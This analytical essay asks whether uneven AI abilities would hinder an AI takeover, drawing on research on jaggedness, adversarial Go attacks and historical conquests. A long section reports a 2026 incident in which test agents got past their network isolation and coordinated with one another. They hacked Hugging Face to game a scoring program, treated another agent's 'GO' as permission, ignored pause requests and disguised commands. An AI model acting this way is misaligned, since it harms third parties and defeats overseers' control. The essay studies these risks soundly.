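Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, proposes a gap that might matter more, between engineering and long-term strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most mental tasks. Developers can improve an ability if they can check the results, and they can check whether a machine part works. To check a long-term strategy, they would have to let the system make a decision and wait years to see how it turned out. Humans evolved under that kind of testing for hundreds of thousands of years.

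Lee thinks evolution did much less for human engineering ability. Somebody had to invent the spear, but everyone else could copy it, so a gift for invention did little for most people's survival. He compares engineering with mental arithmetic. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet hardly anyone can add two seven-digit numbers in their head. Humans may be nearly as bad at engineering and fail to notice because every other animal is worse.

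In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives a similar reason to expect uneven progress. She says AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and coding because developers can reward right answers automatically, whereas nobody has a good way to tell which business strategy will work years later. She adds that AI could remain uneven and still be very disruptive.

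Strategic skill is probably necessary for a plan that has to outmanoeuvre governments over several years, but it may matter less if the plan depends mainly on one invention. Lee himself warns that a system able to engineer self-replicating machines might take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot has. Building such machines would be an extraordinary feat of engineering, and nobody knows whether it is feasible.

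A poor strategist might also find workarounds. Seth Herd, who commented on the essay, argued that thinking for longer can replace talent, and that people learn most of their wisdom from stories of other people's successes and failures, which an AI system can read too. Lee replied that people mostly pass on stories that are surprising or that confirm what they already believe, and that someone who lacks judgment can study them for decades and become only a little wiser. Lee seems right that reading is not enough, since plenty of people know a lot of history and still make terrible decisions. Lee also mentions that the first AGI could build a second one that is better at strategy. The second might not share the first one's goals, so building it could be a strategic blunder, but people would still face a better strategist.

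A system has to realise that it needs a workaround before it can use one. The doctors who answered 95% to the Harvard question had no reason to ask a statistician, because the answer looked right to them. A bad strategist that was confident in its plan would have no reason to think longer either. Lee expects an AGI to be less overconfident than people because it has no ego to protect, but overconfidence can also come from not knowing what one has missed.

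Herd thinks it possible, though moderately unlikely, that a botched takeover attempt would frighten people into preventing a second one. An AI's poor strategy seems to offer real but partial protection. It would help most against long plans that depend on staying hidden, and least against a system that could win with a single invention. Lee similarly concludes only that methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI system are more likely to work than many people assume.

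### Who fills the gap

Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* that a system is only as good as its worst components, and that even a small weakness can keep a very capable AI from taking over a job completely. He describes researchers who used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, thorough summaries of the medical evidence on a question. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations and did in two days what the researchers estimated would normally take about twelve years of work. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

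Some of Mollick's bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability, so they would limit even a system with no weaknesses. AI may find promising drugs much faster than people do, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait to see what happens to them.

Coey uses Kremer's model to work out what happens when people fill the gaps. If it is cheap to split a job into tasks, the sensible choice is to give each task to whichever of the two is better at it:

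best output = product over all tasks of max(human skill, AI skill)

Suppose that a person could do each of the ten steps in the invented plan 80% of the time. Working alone, the person would complete the plan about 11% of the time, and the AI system would complete it 27% of the time. If the person did only the AI's weak step and the AI did the rest, they would succeed 73% of the time, so the AI's unevenness would hardly matter.

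If people make up for an AI system's weakness at work, that weakness could protect them in a takeover, because they could stop helping. But they would have to know what they were helping with, and someone who emails a study's authors for an AI system sees only that small request, without the plan it belongs to.

Splitting up a job can be expensive. Coey notes that in messy jobs, people may have to hand over whole bundles of tasks, good and bad together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show that a firm may do best to leave AI in charge of a step that humans do better, if AI also does the steps on either side. This is presumably because handing the work back and forth would cost the firm more than the occasional mistake. Firms might therefore let AI systems run long stretches of work without human intervention, even where the systems have known weaknesses.

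One can also change the plan instead of the worker. Coey expects people to design new sequences of tasks that use only what AI does well, just as they already reorganise jobs around what machines can do. An AI system that understood its own weaknesses could likewise plan around them, so it might still reach a goal when a weakness blocks the obvious route.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

Economists who study weak links tend to expect them to last. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth will reach only about 2.5% a year by 2075, because the tasks that people still do will hold back the rest. But their work on past growth also shows how much substituting machines for people can achieve. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over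 any new tasks. The 87% figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated in which year.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that their model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. Mollick makes the same point using the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", which means a single problem that holds back a whole technology. For example, for more than a year AI systems could plan a good slide presentation but couldn't make an attractive one. Then Google released a much better image generator, and the systems' other presentation skills became useful almost at once. Mollick expects many such jumps, each with little warning.

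The jumps are sudden partly because the steps' success rates multiply. If the nine other steps in the invented plan each succeed only 70% of the time, raising the weak step from 30% to 90% improves the whole plan from about 1% to 4%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the other steps each succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement takes the plan from 27% to 82%. Coey therefore calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. By the time a very uneven system matches people at what it does worst, it will be far ahead of them at most other things.

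## How uneven are current AI systems, and has that kept them from doing harm?

Whether a weakness protects people from an AI system depends on what that system can and cannot do. Researchers have described the abilities of several systems in some detail. Since July 2026 there has also been a well-documented case of uneven AI systems breaking into another company's computers.

### Putting a number on unevenness

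Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that nobody was yet measuring how uneven AI models are, and they propose an index for it. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, begin by comparing a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, so a z of 2 means that the model is two of these units above the average person. Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one extraordinary score cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks:

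J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N)

Here z̄ is the model's average z. A model that is equally far ahead of people at everything, or equally far behind at everything, has an index of 0. The highest possible value is 3.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

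| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the other task.

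Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, so the example only illustrates the method. The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. The maths average comes from contestants who had already done well in an earlier exam, while the puzzle average comes from people in general. If the maths scores were also compared with people in general, both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3 in maths, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3. With the original groups, even a system with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect maths score is 2.50 standard deviations above the contestants' average and a perfect puzzle score is only 1.57 above the general average.

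The index can't show whether human abilities as a whole are uneven, because the human average has a z of 0 on every task and therefore an index of 0 by construction. Morris and colleagues accept that no single person is equally good at everything, and that even the average of many people has peaks and valleys, but they count a model with the same peaks and valleys as smooth. An individual can still have a positive index. Someone one standard deviation above average in maths and one below at puzzles, for example, would have an index of 1. Measuring the unevenness of the whole species would require a different baseline, such as probability theory or the abilities of chimpanzees. The gap between Gemini's 1.50 and humanity's 0 therefore can't confirm Karpathy's suspicion that language models are spikier than people.

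### Full marks in maths, none in memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on a broader set of ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built on a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
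| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in almost every area, but its scores were also more uneven. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1. Gemini's two scores moved closer together, so whether models are becoming more or less uneven depends partly on the tasks measured.

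In this framework, too, the ideal human profile is flat, since a score of 100 represents a well-educated adult who has mastered everything on the list. Many well-educated adults would fall short. Some missing points matter much more than others. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates quickly, but it gets only 3 points for speed because other tests in that category involve actions such as moving a mouse. Being unable to store memories is much more serious, because a model with this gap could not answer a question next week about a film that someone showed it today.

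Adding up GPT-5's scores for each ability gives 57 points, but multiplying them would give zero, because at least one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the second approach. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, and warn that a system with 90 points overall but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia.

GPT-5 was still useful for a great deal of work because people found workarounds. They gave it a whole software project to read at the start of a task, or connected it to a search engine so that it invented fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Long inputs, for example, take a lot of computation and work badly when a task depends on weeks of experience.

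That is a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 matched an educated adult, but a workaround can be good enough for a particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before a system scores 100 points, including one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks.

### Which weaknesses have lasted?

The scores for GPT-5 are about a year old, and AI has changed a lot since then. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (August 2026) listed abilities that they think AI models still lack or have only in part. These include learning over a lifetime, changing strategy when something isn't working, and metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own thinking). They attribute these gaps to training data, because models become good at what the data captures and these abilities leave few traces in text. For example, people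 seldom write down when they noticed that their plan was failing.

Developers also seldom test for these abilities. Mineault and colleagues looked at 37 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported for models released in late 2025, and found few that required them. That makes it harder for developers to notice the weaknesses, but it also means the evidence for some of the weaknesses is thin.

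Current AI systems still seem to lack lasting memory. Mineault and colleagues write that current models need retraining on enormous datasets to absorb new information. But an AI agent, a model that runs programs and takes actions over many steps, can save notes and read them later, as a forgetful person can keep a diary.

To test metacognition, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to write a web app for practising chess positions in which a player can checkmate in one move. The models could produce a working board with draggable pieces, but most often they set up positions that are impossible in chess. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could have checked the positions with chess software it had already loaded. Instead it kept trying the same failing approach, even after the researchers repeatedly told it what was wrong. Mineault and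 colleagues expect that newer models may have overcome this problem. They also report that models consistently overestimate their own abilities, a more general failing that is probably harder to fix.

AI models seem more flexible than they were, at least on puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average person on ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much worse. But Mineault and colleagues still cite the ARC tests as an example of people quickly working out unfamiliar rules while models struggle. Dropping a bad plan in the middle of real work, which Claude Code failed to do, is also a different skill from working out the rules of a puzzle.

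Reliability on long tasks is the hardest weakness to judge. Mineault and colleagues note that in METR's tests, the length of task that models complete half the time, in human working time, rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 240-fold increase. They then asked how fast success declines as tasks get longer, using this ratio:

length completed 80% of the time / length completed 50% of the time

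If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A lower ratio means that success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos and about 0.04 for people in METR's data. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but are no closer to people in how well they keep going on long tasks.

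This comparison makes people look better than they were. A low ratio can come from doing well on long tasks or from doing badly on short ones. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a ratio of 0.04 implies that they reached 80% only on tasks of under four minutes. On 16-hour tasks they succeeded about 20% of the time, while Mythos succeeded about half the time. If both curves kept their shapes, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks of more than 200 hours, where both would nearly always fail. The curves are not reliable that far out, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Zhao's objection that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can distort such curves applies here too. Still, on these mostly software tasks, an AI model's unreliability no longer looks like a capability gap, because people are unreliable too.

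### Does failing at one thing predict failing at another?

In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, contrasts people, whose related skills tend to go together, with AI models, whose related skills often do not. She supports this with an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Newer models may do better, but models that could solve the original problems should not have had trouble with the altered ones.

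Mitchell's contrast suggests that human abilities are closely linked, which doesn't count against step 1 of the argument, because abilities can be closely correlated and still be very uneven. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo score 90, 80 and 70 at recognising faces, and 30, 20 and 10 at judging probabilities. They rank in the same order on both tasks, yet all three are much better at recognising faces. The correlation describes how people differ from each other, while the argument relies on unevenness that nearly everyone shares, such as finding percentages harder than counts.

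Abilities also rise and fall together across AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found many AI abilities correlate closely with the amount of computing used in training. A model that beats its predecessor at chemistry will therefore probably beat it at law. Mitchell, by contrast, describes unevenness within a single model, where solving one problem is surprisingly weak evidence that the model will solve a similar one.

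This unevenness undermines the common assumption that an AI system that makes simple mistakes can't be dangerous. A chatbot that recommends walking to the garage without the car might still be excellent at breaking into computers, even though a person who made the same mistake would probably be bad at harder tasks too. Likewise, a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence that a model could carry out a long plan against human opposition. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, people have to test it on a similar task.

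### A specialist or a golem

Morris and colleagues think unevenness could make AI safer or more dangerous. A very uneven system might be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several fields by itself. It would need people to fill its gaps, and those people would see more of what it was doing. Morris and colleagues consider such a system arguably less likely to escape human control than one that is good at everything. They would therefore worry if a model's weakest abilities started to catch up, because planning a biological attack, for instance, takes reasoning and specialist knowledge as well as technical skill.

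The opposite danger is that a system that was superb at coding or science but had little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

They have no data for either claim and say that researchers still need to study how unevenness relates to real risks. The claims are compatible because one is about losing control of AI and the other is mainly about accidents and misuse. An uneven system could do a lot of damage even if it were unable to take over anything.

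### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the test that should have had no internet access gained it, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. OpenAI was running the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do.

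Three researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents came to communicate, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

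OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

All of this was an attempt to cheat on a test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. The agents soon found how to work out the codes without breaking in, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. METR's investigators think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online,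 though it agrees that worries about the scoring kept them going. The scoring program never made the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended the day before. METR's investigators do not know why so many ended at once. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in with its own agents, which later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. The next day, it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. It later isolated the research model, paused some of its training of new models and moved staff to security and safety work.

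OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

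Both accounts rely on records that OpenAI supplied. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators also had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the period up to 13 July, so they did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI. The main facts are still probably right, because they are embarrassing for OpenAI, and because Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

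### How much did the agents' weaknesses help?

The agents were impressive hackers, but they had some of the weaknesses that researchers had described. At least one of these weaknesses seems to have made the attack more likely.

The agents were very bad at giving up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents said their task was impossible and carried on anyway. A person with ordinary good sense would have reported that the test was broken. Unlike Claude Code with its chess positions, the agents tried one method after another to get a passing score, but they were inflexible about whether to keep trying.

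The agents' lack of lasting memory mattered less than one might expect, because they could leave themselves notes, which also gave them a way to cooperate. OpenAI found that communication between agents often began when one agent left itself a note and others came across it. Once there was a shared board, agents could continue work that others had started, even after those others' runs had ended.

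Having hundreds of agents did little to correct their mistakes, because they all had the same wrong information. One agent after another accepted the false assumption about the scoring, partly because the published description of the test included such a check. The intelligence analysts who relied on the informant Curveball had a similar problem.

The agents also trusted each other too easily. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation. Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. A few refused to take part, and some sabotaged the transfer of private data.

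Hugging Face still suffered a break-in, despite all the effort the agents wasted. The agents' poor judgement failed the three-part test for whether a gap protects people, mainly because their mistakes set them back so little. They could try things for days without anyone stopping them. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that in a later test, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software setup of its public chatbot. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but both claims are plausible, and neither safeguard depends on the agents being incompetent.

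The incident supports Morris and colleagues' warning about narrow goals better than their hope that uneven systems will need human help. Hundreds of agents did real damage for a test score. They lacked more than common sense, since several wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it. When they needed help, they went to other agents instead of people, so no human had a chance to refuse. They still depended on OpenAI for the computers they ran on.

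The attack therefore shows that an AI system can do serious harm without being good at everything. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, which would leave people with no clear way to regain control. OpenAI regained control soon after it noticed the attack, but this is only limited reassurance because the agents were not trying to stay in power. They did research how to disguise what they had done, and METR's investigators found small-scale disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. But the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. For most of the attack, nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them.

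Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining AI" for a system that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. In the July attack, the agents acquired passwords and access to other companies' machines. The attack did not test whether they could have kept themselves running once OpenAI tried to shut them down.

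## Does the human case hold against an opponent that can exploit weaknesses?

Humans came to dominate other species without facing an opponent that knew what they were doing and looked for their weaknesses. OpenAI's agents also had nobody working against them for most of the July attack. An AI system trying to gain power over humanity would probably face such opponents, which may be the best reason to doubt that human success is a good guide to AI.

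Some animals learn about people and share what they learn. Researchers in Seattle wore a caveman mask while trapping crows, and for years afterwards crows, including some that had never been trapped, scolded anyone wearing it. But no crow could work out that people neglect how rare a disease is when judging whether someone has it, let alone exploit that mistake. People, however, can study an AI system's mistakes, publish them and plan how to exploit them.

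The opponents who have exploited human weaknesses were other humans. In a textbook swindle, a man writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the half who got the right forecast, and splits them again. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. They may well trust him with their savings, because they do not think about the thousands of people who received a wrong forecast. Propagandists exploit a different weakness when they repeat a false claim, since people tend to find familiar statements more believable.

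These tricks move money and power from some people to others, but they don't change humanity's control of other animals. If a rival species had been able to exploit the same weaknesses, humans might have lost a great deal.

### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

The board game Go offers an unusually clear test of what an opponent can gain by exploiting one weakness. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

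KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo then searches ahead. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, purely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's internal settings. Its first strategy, which was close to a technicality, was to trick KataGo into passing too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. The researchers blocked that trick and started again.

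The second strategy would win under any version of the rules of Go. The attacker makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of its own stones. Then the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. A human player would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

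The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a very good home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo but plays ordinary Go very badly. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. KataGo would easily beat Wang.

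Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. He then used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Wang and colleagues report that he also won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

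KataGo seems to have this weakness because it encountered so few rings in training. One of its developers explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, that rings are rare when the program plays itself. What it learns from other fights does not carry over well enough, so it misjudges even some rings that people find simple.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games in one test where KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

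Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs:

- They attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had practised with rings for longer.
- They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new way to win and KataGo learned to stop it.
- They built a new Go program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame.

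Each repaired program lost to a newly trained attacker in a large share of games:

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at only 64 visits, so the programs were playing at superhuman strength when they lost, except perhaps the transformer program, which was about as good as top professionals.

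Researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, expecting to take one back, even though a rule against repeating positions prohibited the recapture. One attacker used this to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead. The developer's explanation, similar to the one for rings, is that the rule almost never affects a game, so the network behaves as though the rule does not exist.

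The repairs helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker that started almost from scratch won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks during those rounds took about 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Still, the last attacker won 42% of games, and its whole training took only about a quarter as much computing as its opponent's.

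These seem to be the latest published results, and they are more than two years old. Other training methods might work better, including those that have succeeded in poker and the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be one of the easier places to fix a weakness, because there are few legal moves, the rules never change, and a human can explain the danger of rings to a novice in a few minutes.

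### When the opponent chooses the situation

The chance that a weakness leads to a defeat depends on how often it comes up:

P(defeat through the weakness) = P(the situation arises) × P(failure in that situation)

Suppose a Go program misjudges 95% of rings of stones, and a ring decides one ordinary game in 10,000. The program will lose only about one game in 10,000 this way, and people may never notice. But if an opponent can create a ring in every game, the program will lose 95% of them, even though it is exactly as good at Go as before.

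The same applies to the invented ten-step plan, which has an 82% chance of success with a workaround only if nobody interferes. If opponents find a trick that lowers one of the nine reliable steps from 99% to 20%, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.99⁸ × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 17%. People therefore don't need to target a known weakness, and an AI system that has worked around its obvious weaknesses may still have others.

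Toner sees something similar in how organisations use AI. Scientists who use it for their own research needn't worry that anyone is trying to make it fail. A company that lets an AI agent read the open web has to worry about this, because a hacker can hide instructions in a web page and the agent may follow them. An army has to expect an enemy to put a lot of effort into such tricks. Toner said in 2025 that AI models were becoming harder to fool, but that people who spent enough time trying could still fool them.

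Having many copies of an AI system would not help much against a trick that works on all of them. Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People using the strategy by hand have beaten both, as well as programs built by other teams.

KataGo had some disadvantages that an AI system seeking power might avoid. It does not learn from one game to the next, so Pelrine could win the fifteenth game the same way as the first. An AI agent that kept notes might fall for a trick only once. The attacker could also lose any number of games while it practised, whereas people fighting a takeover might not get many tries. They could practise on a copy of the AI system beforehand, as long as the copy behaved the same way when tested.

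People would also have to find the AI system's weakness in time. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these flaws before another AI program discovered them. An AI system could presumably search for human weaknesses in the same way, and judging by the doctors' answers to the Harvard question, people would be slow to fix theirs.

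### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Humans have also fought other humans, who are intelligent opponents, and small groups with serious weaknesses have sometimes won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, collected three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while tens of thousands of Inca soldiers were camped nearby. In 1507, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque attacked Hormuz, a port at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, with about 500 men and made it pay tribute. In 1511, he captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with roughly 1,200.

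Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place, and has only moderately better technology and strategy. He therefore thinks a small AI system taking over the world is less far-fetched than many people assume.

The conquerors had obvious gaps in their abilities. Cortés, for example, could not speak Nahuatl, the main language of the Aztec empire. He communicated through a Spaniard who had learned Maya as a captive and through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl.

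The Aztecs and Incas looked for weaknesses in the Spanish and found some. The defenders of Tenochtitlan drove stakes into the lakebed around the city to trap Spanish ships. In 1536, Inca forces besieging the Spanish in Cusco flooded the fields so that horses could not charge. These were good ideas, but by then the Spanish had allies and a foothold.

Historians have disputed the idea that a few hundred Europeans overthrew empires. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes much of the Spanish success to disease, divisions among the peoples they fought, and steel weapons. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed the new emperor, who had just helped drive Cortés out.

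In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler. Atahualpa had just beaten his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war when Pizarro arrived, and some of Huáscar's supporters sided with the Spanish. Restall also points out that conquest took much longer than the famous stories suggest. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572 and the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

Disease is a poor explanation for Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he also had local help, and he mostly took ports that ships could defend. He failed to take Aden in 1513, and the Portuguese did not conquer India.

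Kokotajlo chose his examples because the small force won, and other expeditions did much worse. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. So the three conquests show that a weak newcomer can beat intelligent opponents, but not that it usually does.

The role of local allies is the part of the Spanish conquest that best carries over to AI. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, not because they wanted to live under Spanish rule. A government or company might likewise help an AI system to get ahead of a rival, without wanting it to take over. But Cortés's dependence on the Tlaxcalans also gave them power over him. He lost hundreds of men when he fled Tenochtitlan in 1520, and he would probably have lost the war if Tlaxcala had refused to shelter him. An AI system that still needed human labour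 would be vulnerable in the same way.

The epidemics are a weak precedent for AI, because the Spanish brought smallpox with them by accident. An AI system would have to design or obtain a dangerous disease, which takes considerable ability. It also couldn't count on a civil war to weaken its opponents, though it might try to make existing conflicts worse.

Distance also helped the conquerors. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, so more ships kept coming whatever happened to Cortés, whereas people can reach the data centres that an AI system runs on. Pizarro's opponents had also never dealt with Europeans, while AI developers can test a system for months before releasing it. However, an AI system would know much more about people than Pizarro knew about the Incas.

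### Mistakes on the way to power

The physicist who used Bobby Fischer's chess as an example thinks an AI system's flaws would expose it. In his view, any plan to defeat humanity would include steps that nobody can work out in advance, however intelligent they are. A system might need to guess a password from someone's chat messages, or design proteins that assemble into tiny machines. Protein simulations are approximate, so it would have to run real experiments, some of which would fail. That would take time and give people more chances to notice.

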